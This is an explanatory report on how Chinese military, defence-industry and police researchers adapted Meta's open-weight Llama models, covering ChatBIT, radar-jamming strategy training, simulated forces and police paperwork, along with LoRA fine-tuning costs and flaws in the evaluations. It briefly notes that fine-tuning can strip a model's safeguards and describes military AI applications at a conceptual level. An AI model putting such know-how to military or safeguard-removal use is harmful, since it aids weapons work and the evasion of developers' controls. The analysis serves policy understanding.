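# Chinese military and laboratory use of US open-weight AI models such as Llama

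## Open-weight models, the Llama family and the Chinese institutions involved

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Since 2023 several US companies, above all Facebook's owner, Meta, have published models that anyone can download and alter. Researchers in China have used them, including some who work for the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or for firms and universities that serve it. The best-known result is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work built on Meta's Llama and described in 2024 by a team that included researchers from the PLA's leading research academy. News of ChatBIT intensified a debate in Washington about whether American companies should publish such models at all. That debate has become harder to settle because Chinese companies now publish strong models of their own.

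### What a download contains

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to a user's text. During training, the developer's computers run the model over enormous quantities of text, compare its prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Engineers call the fragments tokens and the numbers parameters, so "13B" in a model's name means 13 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

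A model is closed if the company that trained it keeps the weights on its own servers. The public uses it through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The company can monitor those requests, cut off a customer and fix a fault for every user at once. A model is open-weight if the company puts the weights online for anyone to download. Meta describes Llama as open source, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not, because Meta attaches restrictive conditions and publishes the code for running the model but not the code that trained it.

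In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, examined the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can adapt the model to purposes its developer never planned for. The developer can no longer track who is using the model, withdraw access or moderate what people do with it. Because users run the model on machines they own or rent, they don't have to send the developer any data. NTIA was thinking of hospitals and banks when it made that last point, but it applies to armies too. The questions an intelligence analyst types into a chatbot reveal what the analyst is working on, and with a downloaded model those questions can stay on the army's own computers.

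The developer also cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But anyone who has already saved the file can still share it. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

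The largest models are free to download but need powerful hardware to run. Meta had to cut the precision of the numbers in its biggest Llama model from 16 bits to 8 so that it could run on a single server, and acknowledged that the average developer would find a model of that size hard to work with.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small, specialised set of examples. A law firm that wants a model to draft leases in its own style might gather a few thousand old leases, pair each with the client's instructions, and run the same guess-and-correct procedure over them. The model keeps its general command of English and learns the firm's style. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that the 13B version of Meta's second-generation model took 368,640 hours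 of work by GPUs, the chips that do this kind of computing, which is equivalent to about 42 years on a single chip. The academics who fine-tuned an earlier 13B Llama into a chatbot named Vicuna spent about $300, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, such as refusing certain requests.

Fine-tuning can improve a model, but it does not make a weak model strong. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) briefly fine-tuned their largest model to follow instructions, which raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%. That was a real gain for little effort, but the best comparable OpenAI model scored 77.4%.

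Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a small model on those of a stronger one. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it also works on closed models, provided someone can query them. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5. Open weights make distillation easier because users can run the stronger model on their own machines, without a provider counting their requests.

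### The Llama releases

Three releases matter for what follows.

| Release | Date | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 1.0 to 1.4 | Researchers whom Meta approved, for non-commercial work |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 | Anyone accepting Meta's terms, including businesses |
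| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | More than 15 | Anyone accepting Meta's terms |

The first LLaMA was attractive because it was efficient. In the original paper, Touvron and colleagues showed that the 13B version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks, and it ran on a single GPU. Developing the whole family took 2,048 GPUs roughly five months. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised case-by-case access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. Meta also explained that the training text came mainly from languages with Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The model therefore had little Chinese in it, and Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, found that Chinese researchers named the shortage of Chinese text as one of Llama's main weaknesses.

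Meta's vetting controlled access to LLaMA for about a week. On 3 March 2023, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a link to the model on the forum 4chan, and copies spread from there. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a Meta spokesperson who did not deny the leak and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta asked GitHub to take down at least one user's copy, but people in China and elsewhere could now run LLaMA without Meta's approval. That June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a letter from the US Senate (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the model was open to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". They asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an API instead.

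With Llama 2, Meta stopped vetting users and offered the weights free for research and commercial use, under terms that prohibited some uses. Meta (2023) said it was pleased with the project so far, partly because it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It held back the 34B model because staff had not had time to test it properly for dangerous behaviour. The models it released were useful but not the best available. The 70B version scored 68.9% on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0% but far below GPT-4's 86.4%. On a coding test, it scored 29.9%, compared with GPT-4's 67.0%.

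Llama 3.1 came much closer to the top. Meta trained its 405B version on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) described it as competitive with the leading closed models of the day. It also recommended the model as a source for distillation, and Meta changed its licence to let developers use Llama's output to improve other models. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page supports the claim about quality, using an index of many benchmarks to rank the model second of the 67 that the research group was tracking at its release. By mid-2026 it had fallen to a tie for 169th out of 248. A published model stays available for good, but its value relative to other models falls quickly, so any estimate of what China gained from a particular Llama has to consider when Chinese users got it and what else they could have used at the time.

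### The Chinese institutions

The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the PLA's leading research body. Two of its specialised institutes had authors on the ChatBIT paper: the Military Science Information Research Center, whose staff often write about AI and intelligence analysis, and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The PLA also has its own university, the National University of Defence Technology (NUDT). In September 2024, researchers from two of its colleges published an article on the problems that AI-made fakes cause for analysts who rely on public sources.

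Researchers at two state-owned defence firms that supply the PLA have published work with Llama 2. The firms are the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), one of the country's largest defence conglomerates, and China North Industries Group (NORINCO), an arms maker under US sanctions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, examined who wins the PLA's AI-related contracts. Of the fifteen organisations with the most awards, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and NORINCO was among the three state-owned enterprises that won the most.

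Civilian universities are involved through military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of getting the armed forces and the defence industry to draw on civilian science and business. Singh (2026), who examines what the policy means for India's defence, regards universities and research institutes as the base of China's research system and as key points of contact with the military. Some universities are much closer to the military than others. The group known as the Seven Sons of National Defence has long-standing ties to the defence sector, and its members also appear among the top contract winners in the CSET study. At other universities, the only tie may be a single paper that a professor wrote with a colleague from the AMS.

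"Military-linked" is a broad term. It can describe a serving unit that has bought a model and uses it in its daily work, military researchers running an experiment, defence companies marketing products, or a civilian academic who shares a by-line with an officer. A headline about the Chinese military using Llama could rest on any of these, and they are very different kinds of evidence. A paper by AMS researchers proves that people in the PLA's research system had the model, thought it worth the effort and got some result, but not that any unit adopted what they built.

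*Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the US threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, draws on journal articles, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. It cautions that such sources do not necessarily reflect official PLA policy, and that those who develop or sell these tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. The caution applies most to contractors' publicity. A procurement record is better evidence of demand, because it shows that a buyer intended to spend money, but it does not show whether the purchase was useful.

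### Two questions

In 2023 a Chinese laboratory that wanted a good model to build on had strong reasons to consider Meta's, but by the beginning of 2026 a PLA researcher could find an excellent Chinese model to adapt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. By August 2025 a model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. New American open-weight models were still available, and OpenAI released one that month, its first since 2019.

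What has China gained from US open weights, both in its military projects and in the laboratories that went on to build its own leading models? Would the answer change if those laboratories stopped publishing their best work? Chinese users, including the PLA, might then come to depend on whatever models American companies still release openly.

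## How ChatBIT was built and what its tests showed

Almost everything public about ChatBIT comes from *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a seven-page article by six Chinese researchers. It appeared in June 2024 in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. The researchers set out to build a chatbot for military analysts who work from public material such as news reports and websites. Intelligence services call this open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software.

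Foreign readers learned of ChatBIT on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, published a longer study the same day. Both accounts are useful, but both contain errors about how well rival models performed and which Llama model ChatBIT's developers used, and others have repeated these errors since.

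### The authors and their grant

Three of the six authors, Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and Li Yugang, work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a civilian university that belongs to the Seven Sons of National Defence. Wei Shunping is at Minzu University of China, also a civilian university. The other two are from the Academy of Military Science, Geng Guotong from its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei from its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology.

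Zhang Huaping, the lead author, specializes in processing Chinese text. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software has to identify where each word ends. According to the Beijing Institute of Technology staff profile *Huaping Zhang*, Zhang created ICTCLAS, a well-known program for doing this, and heads the university's NLPIR laboratory.

The ChatBIT article's abstract page lists only one source of funding, grant 4212026 from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian body. The same grant helped pay for *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2023), which the laboratory submitted in March 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT article. The foundation was therefore probably supporting the laboratory's language research in general and may never have considered a military chatbot.

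The name ChatBIT is also older than the article. "BIT" is presumably the university's initials. *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's chatbot on eleven Chinese datasets and closed with a short progress report on "our ChatBIT". It found ChatGPT competitive at summarising and reading comprehension but prone to factual errors when answering from memory. It is uncertain whether that early ChatBIT was the same model. If it was, the military chatbot grew out of a civilian laboratory's project that the two AMS researchers joined or asked to adapt, which would be a very small-scale case of military-civil fusion.

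### From web dialogues to a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues started from the same weakness that the laboratory had found in ChatGPT. Language models hallucinate, meaning they state false things as confidently as true ones. An analyst who has to check every sentence of an answer saves little time by using a model. They judged the models then available too unreliable for direct use in military intelligence work and proposed to fix this by fine-tuning.

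Zhang and colleagues began by collecting about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet, each pairing a possible user question with the reply the model should learn to give. They do not explain in the abstract who wrote the replies. People may have written them, or the team may have used software to turn articles into questions and answers, and the chatbot's quality would depend heavily on which method they used. Cheung lists classified documents and feedback from military personnel among the materials that Chinese researchers have used to adapt Llama, but Zhang and colleagues describe their own set as gathered online, which would mean that ChatBIT learned from publicly available material.

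The researchers used LLaMA-13B as the base model, whose 26 gigabytes of 16-bit weights fit on one good GPU. They then fine-tuned it on the dialogues, so it learned to answer in the style of the recorded replies.

The team tested ChatBIT by putting questions about military knowledge to it and to Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American academics made from the first LLaMA in 2023. Both models derive from that LLaMA and have the same number of parameters, so any difference between them should come mainly from the fine-tuning. That made Vicuna a sensible choice for testing whether fine-tuning on military dialogues helps, but the comparison can't show how good ChatBIT is, because by June 2024 Vicuna-13B was far behind the best models.

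Joelle Pineau, a vice president for AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per record, the whole set comes to 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the trillion on which Meta trained LLaMA-13B. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Zhang and colleagues were fine-tuning a model that Meta had already taught language, and 100,000 examples is a normal size for fine-tuning. The Stanford team behind Alpaca used 52,000. Pineau also doubted whether the work had added any real capability, which is a stronger objection.

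The abstract lists the base model, the approximate number of records, the rival model and the four scores used. It does not include the number of passes through the data, the size of the adjustments, the hardware or the number of model weights changed. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power.

### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

The number of weights changed largely determines the cost. Cheung calls LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a crucial technique in Chinese work on Llama and cites the ChatBIT article in support, so Zhang and colleagues probably used LoRA.

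Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and for each one the training program must also store the latest correction, two running averages of past corrections and usually a more precise copy of the weight. The total is commonly 16 bytes per weight, or 208 gigabytes for 13 billion weights. A standard Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

LoRA avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small supplement. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. In LLaMA-13B these lists are 5,120 numbers long, so a square matrix *W* that turns one such list into another has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, about 26.2 million. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, who work at the engineering university of China's paramilitary police, describe the supplement as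 a pair of thin matrices. The first, *B*, has 5,120 rows and *r* columns. The second, *A*, has *r* rows and 5,120 columns. Multiplied together they give a full-sized grid, and the adapted model uses

*W* + *BA*

where the original used *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*. At the start *B* contains only zeros, so the model behaves exactly as it did before, and its behaviour drifts from there as the examples go by.

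The engineer chooses *r*, which is called the rank. Take a rank of 8. Each thin matrix then has 5,120 × 8 = 40,960 entries, and the pair has 81,920, which is 1/320 of what *W* contains. LLaMA-13B has 40 layers, and each layer includes several attention matrices, which govern how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next. Suppose the engineer attaches a pair to two attention matrices in every layer. The total is

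2 × 40 × 81,920 = 6,553,600

or about 6.6 million trainable numbers, some 0.05% of 13 billion. At 16 bytes apiece they add roughly 105 megabytes to the 26 gigabytes of frozen weights. With some working space for the calculation, the job fits on a single H100. The finished supplement, stored at 16 bits, is a file of about 13 megabytes, which a researcher could send by email.

The rank and the choice of matrices are illustrative, but any similar settings lead to the same conclusion. Almost any university laboratory could afford to make something like ChatBIT, so one can infer very little from its existence about the PLA's computing power or how much it is prepared to spend. A small supplement is also better suited to teaching a model a vocabulary, a format and a manner of answering than to teaching it a large body of new facts, which an intelligence analyst would want most.

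### What the scores measure

ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B on all four automatic scores that Zhang and colleagues used. Each score measures how many words a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | How many of the answer's words and short phrases also occur in the reference | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words that the answer and the reference share | 3.21 |
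| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words that they share | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed | 1.59 |

Researchers devised BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. The source text restricts what a good translation or summary can contain, so a good one will probably share many words with one that a person wrote. But people can answer open questions correctly in many ways.

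ROUGE and BLEU measure word overlap, so a wrong answer can score higher than a roughly right one. Suppose the reference answer is "the laboratory develops sensors for the army", and one model answers "the laboratory develops sensors for the navy". Six of the wrong answer's seven words match, as do five of its six word pairs, so it scores 86 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 83 on ROUGE-2. BLEU normally takes the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, multiplies them and takes the fourth root. Here the shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, their product is 3/7, and the score is 81. BLEU also penalizes answers shorter than the reference, but this one is the same length. A second model answers "its scientists build detection equipment that soldiers use". This is roughly right but scores zero on all three measures because it shares no words with the reference.

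A model can score higher on these tests by phrasing its answers like the reference answers. ChatBIT, unlike Vicuna, was fine-tuned on 100,000 military dialogues. If the team took its test questions from the same collection, as is usual, the reference answers would resemble ChatBIT's training material in length, layout and stock phrases. Fine-tuning would then raise all four scores even if the model had learned no new facts. The four scores are also not independent evidence, because they all measure the same overlap with the reference answers.

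Language may also account for part of the lead. Meta trained the first LLaMA on very little Chinese, and Vicuna was built on LLaMA. If the dialogues and the test were in Chinese, as seems likely for a Chinese military audience, ChatBIT had 100,000 extra training dialogues in the language of the test. The team could have separated the two effects by fine-tuning a second copy of LLaMA-13B on the same amount of ordinary Chinese conversation. A lead over that model would have been much better evidence that the military content mattered.

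The size of the lead is hard to judge because the abstract gives only the gains, not the scores themselves. The scores must run from 0 to 100, because no lead could exceed one point on the other usual scale, from 0 to 1. A gain of 2.39 would be large for a model that started at 5 but minor for one that started at 40. The abstract reports the gains to four decimal places, which is more precision than this kind of test can support unless it has a very large number of questions.

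Pomfret and Pang wrote that the researchers did not elaborate on how they defined performance. That is slightly harsh, since the abstract names all four scores. The bigger problem is that the scores do not measure hallucination, which Zhang and colleagues set out to reduce. They conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but word overlap cannot establish that, as the army and navy example shows. Testing for hallucination requires someone who knows the subject to read the answers and count the false statements.

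### The two sample answers

Cheung describes two of the article's sample answers. Asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and accurate account that covered the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna-13B got the answer wrong. Asked about the "combat power contribution rate" and its correlation with combat effectiveness, which are measures for evaluating weapons, ChatBIT analysed the subject in some depth, while Vicuna's explanation was superficial.

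The first answer is better evidence than any of the scores because a reader can check it. It shows that ChatBIT was right on at least one question of fact where a similar model was wrong. But the answer was easy to look up. The laboratory is a public body that describes its work online, so an analyst with a search engine could have found the same information in about a minute. The second answer suggests that ChatBIT had learned some of the technical vocabulary of Chinese military writing. However, depth is a matter of opinion, and a long answer full of the right terms can seem deep to a reader who doesn't check it.

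Two example answers are too few to show how often ChatBIT is right, which an analyst would need to know before deciding whether to trust it. Authors naturally publish examples that favour their own system, and a model that hallucinated on a third of all questions could still produce two good answers.

### Where "90% of GPT-4" came from

The common description of ChatBIT as about 90% as capable as GPT-4 uses a number that began with Vicuna, not one from a test of ChatBIT. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when Vicuna appeared.

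In March 2023 Vicuna's makers gave the same questions to Vicuna and ChatGPT and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. They reported that Vicuna reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 itself was not tested, and ChatGPT at that time normally ran on GPT-3.5, a considerably weaker model.

Cheung, citing Vicuna's makers, wrote that Vicuna had "allegedly" achieved roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance. This made GPT-4 the model Vicuna was compared with, when it had been the judge. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's powerful ChatGPT-4", a name that combines ChatGPT and GPT-4. They applied the figure to the models ChatBIT had beaten, but some headlines then applied it to ChatBIT itself.

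ChatBIT's higher score than Vicuna doesn't show that it is at least as close to OpenAI's models as Vicuna was, because the two comparisons measured different things. An AI grader judged Vicuna to be close to ChatGPT on general questions, and such graders tend to favour long and fluent answers. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on word overlap in one specialised field, which it could have done while getting worse at everything else.

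The claim is also implausible. The largest model in the first LLaMA family has five times as many parameters as ChatBIT's 13B base model, yet it scored far below GPT-4 on the MMLU exam. Training on 100,000 dialogues is very unlikely to have brought the 13B model close to GPT-4 on any broad test.

### Which Llama it was

Meta released a 13B model in each of the first two generations of Llama, and accounts of ChatBIT disagree about which one the team used. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract, the capitalization Meta used for the first generation but not the second. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* and Recorded Future also call the model Llama 13B, without a "2".

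The "Llama 2" version of the story spread through a Reuters article by Pomfret and Pang that exists in several wordings. The copy in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B", which was probably the original wording. The Investing.com copy, updated two and a half hours after publication, has "Llama 2 13B" in a sentence that breaks off after the word "Meta". The complete sentence appears in the copy on the South African site Daily Maverick, which dates Meta's release of Llama 2 13B to "February 2023". Meta actually released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July.

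Cheung's account has the same problem. Cheung writes that the 13B model is "based on Llama 2", but then describes a model trained on one trillion tokens that outperforms GPT-3 and that Meta's researchers introduced in a February 2023 paper. These details all match the first LLaMA, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens.

ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA. The authors' own wording should settle this, and even the accounts that name Llama 2 go on to describe its predecessor. If the ChatBIT that the laboratory mentioned in 2023 was the same project, the choice is easy to understand, because Llama 2 was not available in the first half of that year.

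The version of Llama the team used affects both what the case can prove and how they could have obtained the weights. ChatBIT's base model was sixteen months old when the article came out, and Meta had already replaced it, so a Meta spokesperson correctly called it outdated in a statement to Pomfret and Pang. For the first LLaMA, Zhang's group could have applied to Meta as academics or taken one of the leaked copies. For Llama 2, they would only have had to accept Meta's terms on a website.

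### Whether anyone in the PLA uses it

Pomfret and Pang reported that the article does not specify whether ChatBIT had entered service. China's Defence Ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to their questions. The article itself discusses only future uses. The researchers write that, after further refinement, ChatBIT will be used for intelligence analysis, and that they will explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making. According to Cheung, they also argue that the prototype's performance shows it is ready for military question-answering, situational analysis and operational support.

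The ChatBIT abstract does not mention practical use, although another abstract in the same issue does so for a much more modest tool. In *面向国防科技前沿的开源信息主题识别*, Liu and Yu (2024), who work at an aircraft design institute in Chengdu, present a model that identifies the topics of public material about defence technology. Their abstract states that it "has been practically applied" with noticeable results. The omission from the ChatBIT abstract is weak evidence that ChatBIT was a laboratory experiment rather than a tool in daily use, since a military author might have reasons to keep quiet about a working system.

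Cheung told Pomfret and Pang that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts "systematically researching" open models, Meta's in particular, for military purposes. The ChatBIT article supports this carefully worded claim as far as research goes. In a June 2025 review of the wider field, Recorded Future thought the PLA was probably taking first steps towards using generative AI in intelligence work, but found it unclear how far the PLA would go or how well the tools would perform.

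One of the military authors, Geng Guotong, continued the same kind of work. In December 2024, six months after the ChatBIT article, Geng's institute filed a patent application, with Geng as the first-named inventor, for a method of fine-tuning a general language model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Like the ChatBIT article, the application starts from the premise that general models lack the understanding and judgement that military open-source intelligence requires. According to Recorded Future, it refers to Llama and to BLOOM, an open-weight model from the international research project BigScience. It also discusses three Chinese model families, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan. By then, the institute was treating Llama as one of several possible base models.

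## Electronic warfare, simulation and policing projects built on Llama

ChatBIT became the best-known case, but other Chinese researchers tried Llama on work closer to combat, such as choosing how an aircraft should jam a radar and controlling simulated troops in a training exercise. Police researchers considered using it for paperwork. Most of what foreign readers know about these three projects comes from a study by Cheung, who found the Chinese papers on them. Recorded Future later found another project in a patent application from NUDT, a PLA university.

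| Institution | Base model | Task | Result in English-language accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC | Llama 2 | Choosing radar-jamming settings | Reward score about 25–31% higher in simulation |
| A science institute of NORINCO | Llama 2 70B | Controlling simulated forces | None |
| Police in Yueqing, Zhejiang province | Llama, version unclear | Summarising reports and sorting incidents | None |
| NUDT | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | Processing satellite data | An example, without a score |

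### Jamming a radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. An aircraft can defend itself by transmitting noise that drowns out its own echo, or false echoes that appear on the enemy's screen as extra aircraft. For both methods, its jammer needs the right frequency, power and timing, and must adjust them whenever the radar changes its signal.

Reinforcement learning is one way to automate those choices. A program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives points for good outcomes and gradually learns to favour the actions that earned them. A trained agent reacts quickly, but training can be slow because most random combinations of settings achieve nothing, so the agent learns very little from them.

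In October 2024 Peng Haojie and three co-authors published a paper in the *Journal of Detection & Control* that gave part of the job to Llama 2. According to Cheung, Llama sets the parameters for disrupting the enemy radar at the strategic level, while reinforcement-learning agents make tactical adjustments as the enemy manoeuvres. For example, Llama might select false echoes over noise based on a description of the radar and its distance. The agents would then only have to learn when and where to place the echoes.

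Cheung also cites the paper for direct preference optimisation, a technique in which engineers show the model pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjust the weights to make the better answer more likely. Engineers can easily produce such pairs with a simulator by running two jamming plans against the same radar and marking the higher-scoring one as better.

The South China Morning Post almost certainly covered the same paper. The Decoder summarised its story in *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, and EurAsian Times did so in *China’s J-20 Mighty Dragon’s Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military”*. Neither summary mentions Llama, but the journal, month and subject match. Both attribute the work to AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed the J-20 stealth fighter, and to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven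 Sons. Cheung lists four authors, while the Reuters story on ChatBIT, which also ran in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024), mentions only two AVIC researchers, so the other two may work at the university.

According to The Decoder, the system turns the drone's sensor data into words, passes them to the language model and translates the model's decision into commands for the jammer. It can adapt its attack up to ten times a second. That speed would be hard to reach if the language model made every decision itself. A chip has to read all of the model's weights to produce each token, and the weights of the smallest Llama 2 take up 14 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 4 milliseconds per token and can produce about 24 tokens in a tenth of a second. That is enough for a short command, but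 a chip that fits in a drone would be much slower. Cheung's account, in which the agent handles the fast adjustments, is easier to believe.

The aircraft may not need to carry Llama. Cheung translates the paper's title as "Optimization of Air Combat Self-Defense Jamming Strategy Training Driven by Large Language Models", and the passage Reuters quoted is also about training. If Llama only guides the agent while it learns in the simulator, the aircraft can carry just the agent, which is a far smaller program. Still, EurAsian Times lists miniaturisation and chip production among the remaining difficulties, so the researchers may hope to put the whole system on board eventually.

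### What a 25 to 31% higher reward means

Cheung reports that adding Llama 2 raised the reward score by about 25–31%. Engineers assign the points for whatever they want the agent to do, so the percentage means little without the scoring rules.

The agent's score could rise by 25% without making the aircraft any safer. In a hypothetical scoring system, the agent gains one point for every second that the radar fails to track the aircraft and loses half a point for every wasted jamming action. Without Llama, it hides the aircraft for 60 seconds and wastes 40 actions, scoring 60 − 20 = 40 points. It could reach 50 points by hiding the aircraft for 70 seconds with the same waste, or by hiding it for the same 60 seconds and wasting only 20 actions. Cheung interprets the actual result as a mixture of more successful jamming and fewer ineffective actions, but does not give the proportions.

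The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the engineers in this example had awarded 60 points for completing the flight, the scores would be 100 and 110, and the same improvement in behaviour would be a 10% rise.

In one simulator, under the authors' own scoring, the system with Llama did better than the system they compared it with, presumably the agent alone. That is a respectable research finding, but it does not mean that radars would track Chinese aircraft 25% less often, or that missiles would hit fewer of them. The agent practised against a simulated radar, and real air forces keep the details of their radars secret. If the simulation is wrong about how an American radar responds to false echoes, what the agent learned may not work against a real one.

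It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from Llama. A Chinese language model, or a page of rules from an experienced jamming officer, might have narrowed the agent's choices just as well. Peng and colleagues could test this by replacing Llama with each of these in the same system. Without that comparison, the study supports the claim that a language model can help with jamming strategy, but it is weak evidence that China needed an American model.

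The press made larger claims. EurAsian Times relayed the claim that the system beat seasoned human experts, on the grounds that it makes up to ten decisions a second, compared with one or two for a person, and creates more false targets per minute. Both are measures of speed, and almost any automatic jammer would be faster than a person. The outlet's headline described a system that "can attack enemy radars", but the article twice describes the research as experimental.

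In a later study, *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for a more modest purpose, which they present as giving friendly drones a tougher opponent in training. The researchers, who work at Beihang University, Northeastern University in Shenyang and the state-owned defence group CETC, built a simulator in which drones try to communicate while an opponent jams them. A language model plans the opponent's flight path and revises it after feedback. This often earned the opponent higher rewards than flying a fixed path did, though a fixed path is easy to beat because it never reacts. A model can serve this purpose without much radio expertise, as long as its moves are harder to predict than a script's.

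### Simulated troops

Researchers at NORINCO intended the same use for ground combat. Armies train officers against computer-generated forces, simulated units that move and shoot without a person controlling each one. These units traditionally follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, so officers learn to predict them after training against them a few times.

Li Guangyun and two co-authors, from a science institute within NORINCO, presented a paper at a systems engineering conference in Yunnan in August 2024. It explored using models such as Llama 2 to control simulated forces. At the strategic level, according to Cheung, the model processes data about the environment so that units can make decisions that suit their mission. At the tactical level, it supplies varied behaviour scripts, which the units follow while reacting to terrain, threats and enemy movements.

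One of the paper's illustrations shows a learning loop for training Llama 2 70B. Cheung also cites the paper for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Instructors could use it to teach a simulated commander to behave more like a real one. Cheung gives no test result and writes only that the approach could improve PLA training. A convincing test would compare officers trained against Llama with officers trained against the old scripts.

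Training simulations are a sensible place for an army to start using language models, because a bad order from the model would spoil an exercise without killing anyone. A 70B model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits across two H100s, which an army can install in a training centre but not in a vehicle.

Not every experiment of this kind needed open weights. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming* (2024), Chen and Chu of the Aviation Industry Development Research Center of China in Beijing used OpenAI's closed GPT-4. In their scenario, a player commands an aircraft that has to strike a defended command building without knowing where the defences are. The player describes the situation to GPT-4, follows its advice and reports what happened. Chen and Chu concluded that the advice could significantly improve results, but that misleading prompts could cause the model to make errors.

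They could use GPT-4 because they were playing a commercial game, *Command: Modern Operations*, with an invented scenario. A PLA staff would risk exposing a real war plan by entering it into an American company's website. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid that risk, but by 2024 the PLA could do this with Chinese models as well as American ones. In October 2024, two months after Li's presentation, another NORINCO institute filed a patent application for a military intelligence model. Recorded Future found that it used ChatGLM, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University.

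### Police reports in Yueqing

The policing work is the least military of these projects and probably the easiest to put into practice. In August 2024, the *Journal of Zhejiang Police College* published an article by Cheng Shi and Ye Chunyang on the Yueqing police force's experience with AI. Cheung discusses it together with an article that Xu Weijun and two co-authors published in the June 2024 issue of *China Security and Protection*. Xu's article is probably the June paper on "intelligence policing" that Dawn mentions.

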